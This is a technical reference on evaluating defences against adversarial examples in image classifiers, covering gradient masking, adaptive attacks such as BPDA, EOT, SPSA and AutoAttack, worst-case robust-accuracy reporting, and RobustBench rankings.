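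Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence includes a step with no useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel value to the nearest tenth. Values of 0.47 and 0.48 both become 0.5, so a tiny change has no effect and the gradient is zero. A larger change, from 0.47 to 0.56, does have an effect because it raises the rounded value to 0.6. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) gets around the problem by using the real defence on the forward pass and a smooth stand-in on the backward pass. For rounding, the stand-in can be the identity function, which has a slope of 1. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but over many steps it usually leads to an adversarial example. Using the stand-in on both passes worked much less well, or not at all.

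Defences that make random choices, such as resizing the image by a random amount, produce stochastic gradients. A gradient computed for one random choice may be useless for the next. Attackers can address this by averaging the gradient over many choices, a method called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). If the true gradient for a pixel value is 1, and the randomness adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 4, a single sample has the correct sign only 60% of the time, while the average of 25 samples has it 89% of the time. Averaging 25 samples takes 25 times as many queries per step.

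Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a long chain of computations. PixelDefend, for example, uses a generative model to clean an image step by step before classification. If each of 100 steps halves the gradient, about 10^−30 of it remains. An attacker can use BPDA to skip the chain on the backward pass. The attacker can also use a change of variables to search only images that the cleaning step would leave unchanged, so that the gradient need not pass through that step.

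The new attacks had the following effects on some of the defences:

| Defence | Masking | Accuracy in the original evaluation | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | Shattered | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations (the strongest ones) | Shattered and stochastic | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
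| PixelDefend | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.031. The new attack reduced this to 30%, below the 47% that Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The encoding probably lowered accuracy because the attack used in training was too weak to prepare the network for a stronger one.

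The only two defences that did not mask gradients were adversarial training and a variant of it that needed less computation and had a more modest claim. The attacks could not refute the claims made for either.

### Searching without gradients

Uesato and colleagues reached similar conclusions at about the same time by a different method. They defined a defence's obscurity to an attack as the amount by which accuracy under that attack exceeds the true accuracy under the worst permitted change. Nobody can compute this gap exactly, but a stronger attack gives a lower bound on it. If one attack leaves 75% accuracy and another leaves 10%, the obscurity to the weaker attack is at least 65 percentage points.

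Their main tool was SPSA, an old optimisation method that estimates a slope from the model's outputs alone. Each estimate uses the margin loss, f, and works as follows:

1. Choose a random direction v, in which every entry is 1 or −1.
2. Compute the loss at x + sv and at x − sv, where s is a small fixed distance.
3. Divide the difference between the two losses by 2s, and multiply v by the result.
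4. Repeat with other random directions and average the estimates.

SPSA averages estimates of the slope, each made by comparing the loss at two points, and uses the average in place of the gradient in an ordinary iterative attack. Because the points are a measurable distance apart, it can detect a slope across the flat steps that rounding produces. It needs no backward passes, but it is orders of magnitude less efficient than a gradient attack when the gradients are good.

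They repeated the original evaluations under common conditions, so the PixelDefend figure here is not comparable with the one in the previous table:

| Defence | Data and L∞ budget | Repeated original evaluation | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 75% | Under 10% (SPSA) |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2 levels | 15% | 0% (SPSA) |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2 levels | 36% | Under 1% (averaged gradients) |
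| Denoiser | ImageNet, 2 levels | 75% | 0% (PGD through the whole model) |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 47% | 51% (SPSA) |

SPSA was weaker than PGD against adversarial training, and it succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. This is some evidence that PGD missed few adversarial examples, although a poor gradient-free search could also produce this result.

### Thirteen defences, most with their own adaptive attacks

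Almost no defence papers included adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry picked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and circumvented every one. Most of the thirteen defence papers had tried adaptive attacks, though the case studies mention three that had not.

Ensemble Diversity, which trains several networks to disagree about the wrong classes, is the most instructive case for the attacks in this reference. Its designers tested it with FGSM, BIM, PGD, MI-FGSM, Carlini-Wagner and others, and reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.01. But BIM, PGD and MI-FGSM are so similar that when one fails the others usually do too, and all three had run for only ten steps. The new evaluation strengthened the attack one change at a time:

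| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as long | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Repeated runs of that attack | 0% |

Most of the fall came from taking longer steps and more of them, but the last five to seven points required a different method, the Brendel-Bethge attack. It starts from a heavily distorted image that the model already misclassifies, then follows the decision boundary back towards the original. PGD moves outwards from the original, so the two attacks can fail on different images.

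Breaking other defences took much more computation or a new objective. k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input alters which values are kept, so the loss changes abruptly and its gradient is accurate only very close to the input. The designers intended this effect, and reported 50.0% accuracy at 8/255 when they combined the defence with adversarial training. The successful attack averaged gradients at 20,000 random points around the image for each of its 100 steps, or two million gradients per image, and reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

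The Odds are Odd adds random noise to an image and checks how much the logits change. It can detect PGD, which makes the model abnormally confident in the wrong label, and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which normally stops unusually close to the decision boundary. The designers had already tried combining PGD with averaging over the noise. This dealt with the randomness but had little success, because PGD's loss still produced the abnormal confidence. A later attack changed the loss so that the adversarial image's logits matched those of an ordinary image from another class. This reduced the detection rate from a reported 71.4% to 17%, and adding the averaging reduced it to zero.

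Mixup Inference blends each input with other images before classifying it. Its designers tested it with an adaptive attack that averaged the final perturbations from several attacks that did not include the blending, which left accuracy at about 57%. Computing gradients through the blending at every step reduced accuracy to 43.9%, about the same as the 42.5% the network achieved without Mixup Inference.

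The attacks on the thirteen defences used known techniques and were generally simpler than those in the defences' original papers. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen. Combining defences does not solve the problem either. Adaptive attacks in *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) defeated combinations of detectors with little distortion, and the combinations were not significantly more resistant than their components.

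### Signs that an attack is failing

One of the thirteen defences, based on error-correcting codes, reported an impossible robust accuracy of nearly 40% on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.5. With that budget an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, which gets a single label, so accuracy cannot exceed 10% on a test set with ten equal classes. The designers' attack must therefore have missed adversarial examples, although they took the fall in accuracy at large budgets as evidence against gradient masking. The new evaluation removed a numerically unstable step and switched to the margin loss, which reduced accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from the reported 57% to below 5%.

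*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists this sign and four others: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, transfer attacks beat white-box ones, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, and allowing larger perturbations does not increase success. Thermometer encoding's own paper showed stronger transfer attacks, with accuracy of 67% on transferred examples and 80% under the white-box attack. A defence is also suspect if an adaptive attack does hardly better than one that ignores the defence. Masking may occur without any of these signs, so their absence does not show that a defence is robust.

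A defence sometimes passes because of an error in the attack's code. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) divides attack failures into those caused by the loss landscape, such as masked gradients, and those caused by the attack's optimisation. It describes an error in the PGD implementations of the four most-used Python libraries for such attacks: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. They returned the last point on the attack's path, even when an earlier point had fooled the model. If PGD succeeds at step 40 but drifts back across the boundary by step 100, the image is wrongly counted as robust. An automatic check can catch this error by looking for any success along the path, and returning the successful point fixes it.

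AutoAttack has a related problem in transfer tests. When it fails on the surrogate, it returns the original image and discards a perturbed one that might have fooled the target. This doesn't affect white-box results.

### Recent defences

Gradient masking still appears in new defences, sometimes by design. Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2022), in *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness*, passed the logits through a sigmoid or tanh function before the softmax. They trained with a high temperature and removed it afterwards, as in defensive distillation. This drives the functions to their flat ends, where the gradient is close to zero for both targeted and untargeted attacks. But both functions are strictly increasing, so apart from rounding they cannot change which class has the highest score. The obvious adaptive attack computes the margin loss on the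 values that enter the function, which avoids the flat ends.

Nicholas Carlini found a bug in the evaluation code for Sabre, a defence published at a leading security conference in 2024. Fixing one line brought Sabre's robust accuracy to 0%. Ensemble Everything Everywhere, also from 2024, combines predictions from several layers of a network and several noisy resolutions of the image. Its randomness and its method of combining predictions masked the gradients, and a group including Carlini and Tramèr removed most of its reported robustness with standard adaptive techniques. Studies of defences for language models have found similar failures.

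A defence from June 2026 has not yet had such a test. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Singelée and colleagues, 2026) trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning. The network guesses a label, partly at random, and training reinforces the guess if it is correct. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained this way had 55.77% accuracy under PGD, compared with 5.00% for the same network with ordinary training. The attack used 250 steps and an L2 budget of 7, 14 times the usual 0.5.

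Their other attacks show that this advantage is mostly masking, as Zou and colleagues largely acknowledge:

| Attack | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, L2 budget of 7 | 5.00% | 55.77% |
| PGD, L∞ budget of 8/255 | 13.35% | 15.76% |
| APGD with cross-entropy | 15.42% | 16.71% |
| Square, a gradient-free attack | 11.60% | 11.96% |
| Transfer from the ordinary network, L2 budget of 7 | – | 8.29% |

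Transferred examples lowered the network's accuracy far more than the white-box attack did. Raising the L2 budget from 1 to 2 reduced accuracy only from 70.11% to 69.05%. Successive gradients often pointed in opposing directions during the attack, so PGD made little progress.

PGD also seems to have been weak against the undefended networks. An ordinary ResNet-18 kept 46.08% accuracy at an L2 budget of 7, whereas the original Carlini-Wagner attack fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with an average L2 change of 0.17. Zou and colleagues attribute the ResNet-18 result to smoother representations in deeper networks, but a failing attack is a more likely explanation. They used the CleverHans version of PGD, and if it still returned the last point on the path, some of the apparent robustness could come from adversarial examples that the code found earlier and discarded.

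Their stronger claim is for combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training. The combined network kept 36.27% accuracy under APGD, compared with 24.87% for ordinary adversarial training, and it also did better under Square. The lead may be real, but the L2 results again overstate it. The combined network had 48.63% accuracy when PGD attacked it directly but only 22.56% on examples transferred from the adversarially trained network, so its true robust accuracy at that budget can't exceed 22.56%.

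A proper test would average gradients over nearby points, count an attack as successful if any step along its path fools the network, and start some white-box runs from transferred examples. It would also need a better baseline, because both adversarially trained networks learned from FGSM examples, and reinforcement learning used 2,000 passes through the data, compared with 100 for the ordinary network. Training the ordinary network for 2,000 passes on PGD examples would show whether reinforcement learning itself adds anything. Zou and colleagues say that attacks designed for their networks have not yet been tried.

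### Why use the strongest attack available?

A claim of 50% robust accuracy covers every change within the budget, including those that no published attack would find. Failed attacks can't prove the claim, so an evaluator should test it with the attack most likely to refute it.

The strongest attack depends on the defence. PGD beat SPSA on an adversarially trained network, but SPSA was far better against PixelDefend, where useful gradients were hard to obtain. A fixed list of attacks can't include the right loss for a detector that doesn't exist yet. It can also mislead researchers who keep adjusting a defence until it passes, because they may select for whatever makes those particular attacks fail.

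The true robust accuracy of a fixed model at a fixed budget doesn't change when someone invents a better attack. The better attack can only lower the estimate, which brings it closer to the truth. This answers critics who may object that the standard changes with each new attack. The standard can also be met, since adversarial training survived both of the 2018 studies with its claims intact.

A more serious problem is that if each defence faces a different attack, a gap between two results may reflect the skill of the attackers. The new evaluation of Mixup Inference, for example, stopped at 43.9% partly because further attacks would have taken too much computation, so that figure is not a fair basis for ranking it against a defence that faced a longer attack. The best answer is to run a common set of attacks on every defence, which allows a rough comparison, and then add adaptive attacks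 to test whether each result can be trusted. The final figures would still not be fully comparable, but a shared test is also unfair if it misses most adversarial examples for one defence.

Many real attackers know less than a white-box evaluator. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) examines whether defences that fall to adaptive white-box attacks might still be useful against weaker attackers, and tests nine of them against adaptive attackers of varying strength. Such protection can be worth having. Uesato and colleagues regarded the winning denoiser as real progress against attackers without access to the model, even though they had reduced its white-box accuracy to zero. But a defence with this aim should be presented only as protection against weaker attackers.

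Keeping a defence secret may also protect it less than its designers hope. When Carlini and Wagner gave an attacker only half of the training data and no access to the defended model, their attack on the eleventh-class detector still succeeded 98% of the time. A failed transfer attack is also weak evidence of robustness. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't refute a claim of less than about 50% robust accuracy.

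The remaining objection is that adaptive attacks take skill and time. Someone has to read the code, work out why an attack fails and design a better one, and a defence's own designers have little incentive to break it. Limiting the attacker's computation is not a good solution, because a model is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds per image instead of one. Designers can make the work easier by publishing their code and trained models, which were missing for seven of the ten detectors in the 2017 study. They can also start with simple improvements to the attack, since longer steps and more iterations accounted for most of the success against Ensemble Diversity.

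AI agents could further reduce the effort needed to break defences. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry wrote that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own adjustments. Five years later, the AutoAdvExBench benchmark tested whether language models could make those adjustments by themselves. One agent broke 75% of the defences written as teaching exercises, but only 13% of those in real research code. The models tested were available in early 2025, so these results are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

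## Reporting robust accuracy under several attacks, 2019 to 2026

When an evaluator runs several attacks on one model, an image should count as robust only if every attack fails on it. This per-example worst case follows from the definition of robust accuracy, because any successful change within the budget shows that the model is not robust at that image, whichever attack found it.

Suppose a model classifies ten images correctly, and an evaluator runs three attacks with the same norm and budget:

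| Attack | Images it breaks | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 60% |
| B | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 60% |
| C | 1, 2, 7 | 70% |
| Per-example worst case | 1 to 7 | 30% |

The mean of the three accuracies is 63% and the lowest is 60%, but the model withstands all three attacks only on images 8, 9 and 10. Write r_a(x) = 1 if the model still classifies image x correctly after attack a, and 0 if it does not. The worst case is then

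the average over images x of [ the minimum over attacks a of r_a(x) ]

Averaging over images first and then taking the minimum over attacks gives 60%, which reflects only the strongest single attack. All of these figures are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy, and 30% is the tightest.

Adding weak attacks also raises the mean. If the evaluator adds an attack that always fails, the mean rises from 63% to 72.5%, although the model is the same. The worst case stays at 30%, and adding attacks can never raise it.

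Readers cannot work out worst-case accuracy from the separate accuracies, because it depends on how much the sets of images misclassified under each attack overlap. If a model scores 60%, 60% and 70% against three attacks on the same ten images, its worst-case accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. The evaluator therefore has to record the outcome of each attack on every image. Images that the model misclassifies before any attack count as failures.

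### DeepSec and the cost of averaging

In 2019, Ling and colleagues presented DeepSec, a software platform for comparing attacks and defences. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform*, objected that it judged defences by their average result. Ling and colleagues had highlighted NAT, a weak form of adversarial training, as the defence with the highest average security on CIFAR-10. Earlier attacks had shown that NAT was less accurate than Mądry and colleagues' PGD training in every norm.

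Some of DeepSec's averages also combined different norms. Carlini explained that a figure of 60% robustness meant that an attacker who picks a norm at random (L∞ 50% of the time, L2 45% and L0 5%), and then a random attack for that norm, fails 60% of the time. No attacker would choose attacks this way. The figure also depends on which attacks the platform includes, so adding more L0 attacks could change a defence's score even if the defence stayed the same.

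Averaging can't fully explain NAT's lead, because DeepSec had other problems. It computed its adversarial examples on undefended models and transferred them to the defences. It also trained its version of the PGD defence for 20 epochs instead of 83, on a network that was too small. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, DeepSec's FGSM succeeded on 30.4% of images, while Carlini's version succeeded on 66% against the same model. Sixteen runs of DeepSec's FGSM had a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, too large to support many of its comparisons between attacks.

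Another mistake was to compare success rates measured on different images. Against PGD training, a one-step attack towards the least likely class succeeded on 39% of the 134 images that had fooled the undefended model, or about 52 images. Its iterative version succeeded on 16.3% of all 1,000 images, or 163. Comparing the percentages made the one-step attack look stronger, although it succeeded on fewer images.

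### The 2019 checklist

In February 2019, Carlini and colleagues published a checklist of common flaws in evaluations. They included each item because they knew of several broken defences whose flaws it would have revealed. The most serious flaws can invalidate a whole evaluation, and to avoid them an evaluator should:

- state the threat model, including what the attacker knows, and justify the perturbation budget
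- attack the complete defence with adaptive attacks, changing the loss where necessary
- publish the code and trained model
- report accuracy on unaltered images and, for a defence that rejects inputs, how often it rejects ordinary ones
- plot attack success against the budget, up to the point where the attack always succeeds
- compare attacks image by image, and report all their settings

Other items apply to many but not all defences:

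- use attacks that differ in kind, including one without gradients and one that sees only the predicted label
- transfer examples from a model as similar to the defended one as possible
- check that doubling the number of steps does not increase success
- average over any randomness, and find substitutes for steps that have no useful gradient

The remaining items cover special cases, such as trying at least 10,000 random changes per image, removing parts of the defence one at a time, and testing any new attack on a defence already known to be broken. This group also includes the formula for the per-example worst case.

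Publishing a defence's code saves evaluators a great deal of work. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR 2018 defences as evaluating them.

Carlini and colleagues warned readers not to follow the list mechanically, because a useless defence could satisfy every item, while Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the strongest defences, did not satisfy them all. They suggested Carlini-Wagner in L2 and PGD in L∞ as first attacks, but stressed that no attack is strongest against every model.

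### AutoAttack

Some papers tried to follow this advice and still overestimated robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed the lack of a reliable procedure that needed no tuning for each defence. They proposed AutoAttack, which combines four attacks with fixed settings:

| Attack | Type | Effort per image |
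|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Fixed-budget | One run of 100 steps |
| APGD with the targeted DLR loss | Fixed-budget | 100 steps towards each of nine classes |
| Targeted FAB | Minimum-norm | 100 steps towards each of nine classes |
| Square | Fixed-budget, no gradients | Up to 5,000 queries |

The nine target classes are the wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image, which on CIFAR-10 means all of them.

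**APGD.** Ordinary PGD uses the same step size throughout. Long steps explore the permitted region but overshoot, while short steps may never reach the best part of it. APGD (Auto-PGD) starts with long steps and shortens them when progress slows. Each update has two parts:

1. Take an ordinary PGD step of size η from the current image x_k, and clip the result to the budget. Call this point u.
2. Set x_{k+1} = x_k + 0.75 · (u − x_k) + 0.25 · (x_k − x_{k−1}), and clip again.

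The last term, the momentum, adds a quarter of the previous move, so old gradients lose influence much faster than in MI-FGSM with μ = 1.

The initial step size is 2ε, enough to cross the whole budget. APGD reviews it at fixed checkpoints, which for 100 steps fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the loss
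- the step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found has not improved since then

After halving its step size, the attack continues from the point with the highest loss so far. At a budget of 8/255, the step starts at 16 pixel levels and would shrink to a sixteenth of a level if it were halved at every checkpoint.

The two-variable loss from the discussion of BIM, J = 2a − 2a² + b, shows why both the long steps and the halving matter. The budget is 1, and the model errs when J exceeds 1.2. APGD's first four steps are:

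| Step | Point after the step | J |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| 2 | (−0.25, 1) | 0.375 |
| 3 | (0.375, 1) | 1.47 |
| 4 | (1, 1) | 1 |

APGD succeeds at step 3, whereas MI-FGSM with μ = 1 did not succeed in four steps. APGD's next step jumps away again because the step size is still 2, but it keeps the point from step 3. Shorter steps from there would bring it closer to the maximum of 1.5.

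**The DLR loss.** Cross-entropy has almost no gradient when the logits are very large, as defensive distillation showed. The margin loss avoids that problem, but its size still depends on the scale of the logits, so an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss divides the margin by another gap between logits:

DLR = −(z_y − [largest other logit]) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

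Here z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. If the correct class has a logit of 5 and the others have 2 and 1, DLR is −3/4. Multiplying every logit by 100 or adding a constant to all of them leaves DLR at −3/4. DLR is positive only if the model misclassifies the image. The denominator uses the third-largest logit because, with the second-largest, the ratio would be −1 for every correctly classified image and its gradient would be zero.

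AutoAttack uses a targeted version, with t as the target class:

−(z_y − z_t) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2)

For one CIFAR-10 defence, nearly every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero. Its accuracy under APGD was 79.67% with the cross-entropy loss, but 41.16% with the targeted DLR loss.

Croce and Hein compared PGD and APGD on 43 models trained for L∞ robustness. These are average robust accuracies, with the most often successful of six PGD versions in the first row:

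| Attack | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy helped more than replacing PGD. The margin loss did nearly as well as DLR on average, but on individual models it was up to 21 percentage points worse and at most 5 points better.

FAB and Square are included to succeed where APGD fails. FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, approximates the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat and searches for the smallest change that crosses it. Square makes random changes to square patches and keeps those that help the attack. It needs only the model's outputs, so masked gradients do not affect it directly.

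AutoAttack runs its four attacks in order, each only on the images that survived the earlier ones. With the ten images above, A would run on all ten, B on the remaining six and C on the remaining four. That takes 20 runs instead of 30 and gives the same worst-case accuracy of 30%.

The number of images each attack breaks in such a sequence depends on the order of the attacks. B would break two images and C one, although B breaks four and C breaks three when run alone. An AutoAttack log should therefore not be used to rank its component attacks.

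### How far published results fell

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 models from recent defence papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in 48 cases, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 of them and by more than 30 in eight. The typical reduction was about 4 points. The one exception differed by 0.03 points, and its original evaluation had used PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps.

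The table gives the accuracy under each attack alone, then under all four:

| Defence | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, CIFAR-10 | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| PGD training, MNIST | 89.62% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |
| Bilateral adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 58.6% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
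| k-Winners-Take-All, CIFAR-10 | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

The best attack varied by model. Square did best on all nine MNIST models, while FAB failed completely against k-Winners-Take-All, leaving its accuracy at 79.28%, the same as without any attack. APGD with DLR was the most dependable, always coming within 12 points of the best attack, while each of the others trailed the best by at least 59 points on some model.

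In the main results, taking the worst case per image lowered robust accuracy by at most about 2 percentage points compared with AutoAttack's best single attack, a smaller gap than in the ten-image example. Most of AutoAttack's advantage came from including at least one attack that worked on each defence.

Robust accuracy has to be calculated differently for models that make random choices. If such a model classifies an altered image correctly 95% of the time, 20 attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one error, so counting any single error would exaggerate its weakness. Croce and Hein instead averaged over five runs and used whichever attack did best on average for each image. They also averaged 20 gradients per APGD step and left out FAB, whose examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can make them fail. Accuracy was below the reported figure in all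 nine tests of randomised defences, and by more than 10 points in seven.

### RobustBench and its rules

A fixed test makes a public ranking possible. Croce and colleagues built RobustBench around AutoAttack, and the organisers run the test themselves instead of relying on submitted results. Entrants need a publicly available paper and normally have to share their trained model, although they can do so privately. The organisers exclude three kinds of defence that tend to defeat standard attacks without making the model much more robust:

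- Models whose gradients are mostly zero, for example because they round their inputs. Attacks without gradients are usually weaker, and methods such as BPDA need a substitute chosen for the particular defence.
- Models that make random choices. Their gradients are noisy, and the same image can get different labels on different runs, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes.
- Models that run an optimisation loop for each input. Computing gradients through the loop is very difficult or expensive.

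The organisers acknowledge that these rules bias the ranking against some kinds of defence, but they considered reliable results more important than accepting every model.

AutoAttack issues a warning if Square lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks have finished. Square doesn't use gradients, so it should add almost nothing if the gradients are useful. The organisers added the warning because Square lowered the accuracy of a model with the k-Winners-Take-All defence by more than 10 points. Running Square 30 times instead of once reduced that model's accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%. Even 7.40% may be too high, since the adaptive attack by Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry left another network with the same defence at 0.16%.

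The leading results, with the CIFAR-10 L∞ ranking as it stood in April 2026, are:

| Images and budget | Leading model | Date | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 2023 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 2023 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | Swin-L | 2023 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

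Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scores 44.04% in L∞. The current leader has a much larger training set, including 300 million synthetic images. Pan and Yao argue that differences in data, architecture and training time make it hard to tell which training methods are better. The ranking is therefore more useful for finding a robust model than for comparing training methods.

### A common test or one designed for the defence?

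Carlini and colleagues think evaluating a defence with non-adaptive attacks has very limited value, even if the attacks are the best available. The RobustBench organisers reply, in Croce and colleagues' project guide, that robustness can mostly be estimated accurately without adaptive attacks if the benchmark limits which models it accepts. Adaptive attacks take a lot of time and, by definition, are not standardised.

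For 11 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models in the RobustBench rankings, the original papers combined AutoAttack with another strong attack, MultiTargeted. According to RobustBench, this lowered accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.13 percentage points compared with AutoAttack alone. MultiTargeted was not designed for these models, but the results suggest that AutoAttack comes close to what similar gradient attacks can achieve on ordinary adversarially trained networks.

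AutoAttack did much worse when a defence added a new component to a trained network. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a network's internal features, while a neural ODE block passes them through a differential equation. The RobustBench rankings for CIFAR-10 and the RobustBench ranking for CIFAR-100 include the original networks too:

| Addition | Original network | With the addition, AutoAttack | With the addition, best known attack |
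|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 leader | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, 2023 CIFAR-10 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 leader | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block, 2021 CIFAR-10 network | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In every row, the network with the addition appears more robust under AutoAttack, but the best known attack removes the whole gain. That attack was APGD with BPDA for MeanSparse, and AutoAttack combined with examples transferred from the original network for the neural ODE block. The differences of less than a point are too small to show that MeanSparse does harm, but they leave no evidence that it helps. RobustBench marks the AutoAttack result as potentially unreliable for the neural ODE block but not for MeanSparse, so the absence of a warning does not show that a result is reliable.

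These cases support using AutoAttack to compare training methods and also requiring an adaptive attack for any defence that changes how the model processes an input. AutoAttack's designers, Croce and Hein, take a similar position. They called it "the minimal test for any new defense" and did not present it as the ultimate attack. RobustBench also treats adaptive attacks as complementary, and it ranks models by their lowest accuracy under any known attack.

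### How to read a table of attacks

A typical defence paper has columns for PGD-20, CW, MIM and AutoAttack. Here is an invented example for two CIFAR-10 defences at 8/255 in L∞:

| Defence | No attack | PGD-20 | CW | MIM | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 84% | 54% | 52% | 55% | 49% |
| Q | 86% | 63% | 61% | 64% | 41% |

Defence Q is more accurate than P under three of the four attacks, and its mean accuracy over all four is 57%, compared with 53% for P. But Q's robust accuracy is at most 41%, while P's is at most 49%.

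The three columns in which Q does better are not independent evidence. "CW" here is PGD with the margin loss, and MIM is BIM with momentum, so if all three attacks had white-box access, a defence that causes one to miss adversarial examples will often cause the others to miss them too.

The gap between accuracy under PGD-20 and under AutoAttack is 5 points for P and 22 for Q. A gap of about 5 points is unremarkable. For a ResNet-18 with ordinary PGD training, *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists 51.81% under PGD-10, 50.34% under PGD-100, 48.51% under C&W and 46.74% under AutoAttack. A gap of 22 points suggests that Q obstructs PGD, and it may also obstruct parts of AutoAttack. Q should be tested with an adaptive attack before anyone relies on the 41%.

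If another attack gives a lower accuracy than AutoAttack, the lower figure is the better bound on robust accuracy, and the evaluator should find out why AutoAttack missed those examples. Even when AutoAttack gives the lowest figure, combining the results of all the attacks image by image could lower it further. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports such a combined figure for unaltered images, FGSM, PGD-20, PGD-100 and C&W, but reports AutoAttack separately. Including AutoAttack in the combined figure would give a bound at least as tight without running any new attacks.

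The number of test images matters when results are close. For an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 images and 1 point with 10,000. The difference between two models tested on the same images can usually be estimated more precisely than this, because the hard images are the same for both.

The term "robust accuracy" can also obscure which attack was used. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) traces the term to Mądry and colleagues, who used it for accuracy under PGD with a fixed number of steps. A model with 55% accuracy under PGD-20 and another with 50% under AutoAttack may be equally robust.

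### Current practice

Many papers in 2026 still list PGD, C&W and AutoAttack side by side, as *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) does. The choice of column can decide which method appears to win. Pan and Yao's benchmark of fast training methods, which allows no outside training data, tests each network with PGD-10, PGD-20, PGD-50, AutoAttack and another attack called CR. These are some of the CIFAR-10 averages:

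| Training method | PGD-20 | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIET | 56.12% | 55.97% | 49.99% | 49.93% |
| FGSM-UAP | 55.90% | 55.77% | 49.44% | 49.37% |
| NuAT | 54.78% | 54.63% | 50.10% | 50.11% |
| PGD training with weight averaging | 54.28% | 54.17% | 50.49% | 50.51% |

PGD training with weight averaging, which uses a running average of the network's weights, ranks last of the four under PGD-20 but first under AutoAttack. Without averaging, PGD training scored 46.74% under PGD-20 and 44.33% under AutoAttack, which would put it last under both. Going from 20 to 50 PGD steps changes accuracy by less than 0.2 points and leaves the order the same, so more steps of the same attack would not have revealed that the ranking changes under AutoAttack. First and last place are only about 1 point apart under AutoAttack, but the standard deviations over three training runs are much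 smaller, at 0.14 to 0.18 points.

Changing the attack also reverses a ranking on ImageNet. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), a WideResNet-50-2 has higher robust accuracy than a small vision transformer, XCiT-S12, under PGD-100 (48.4% to 46.0%), but lower under AutoAttack (42.4% to 43.1%). The AutoAttack difference is only seven of the 1,000 test images. RobustBench's results also put the transformer ahead, by 41.78% to 40.60%.

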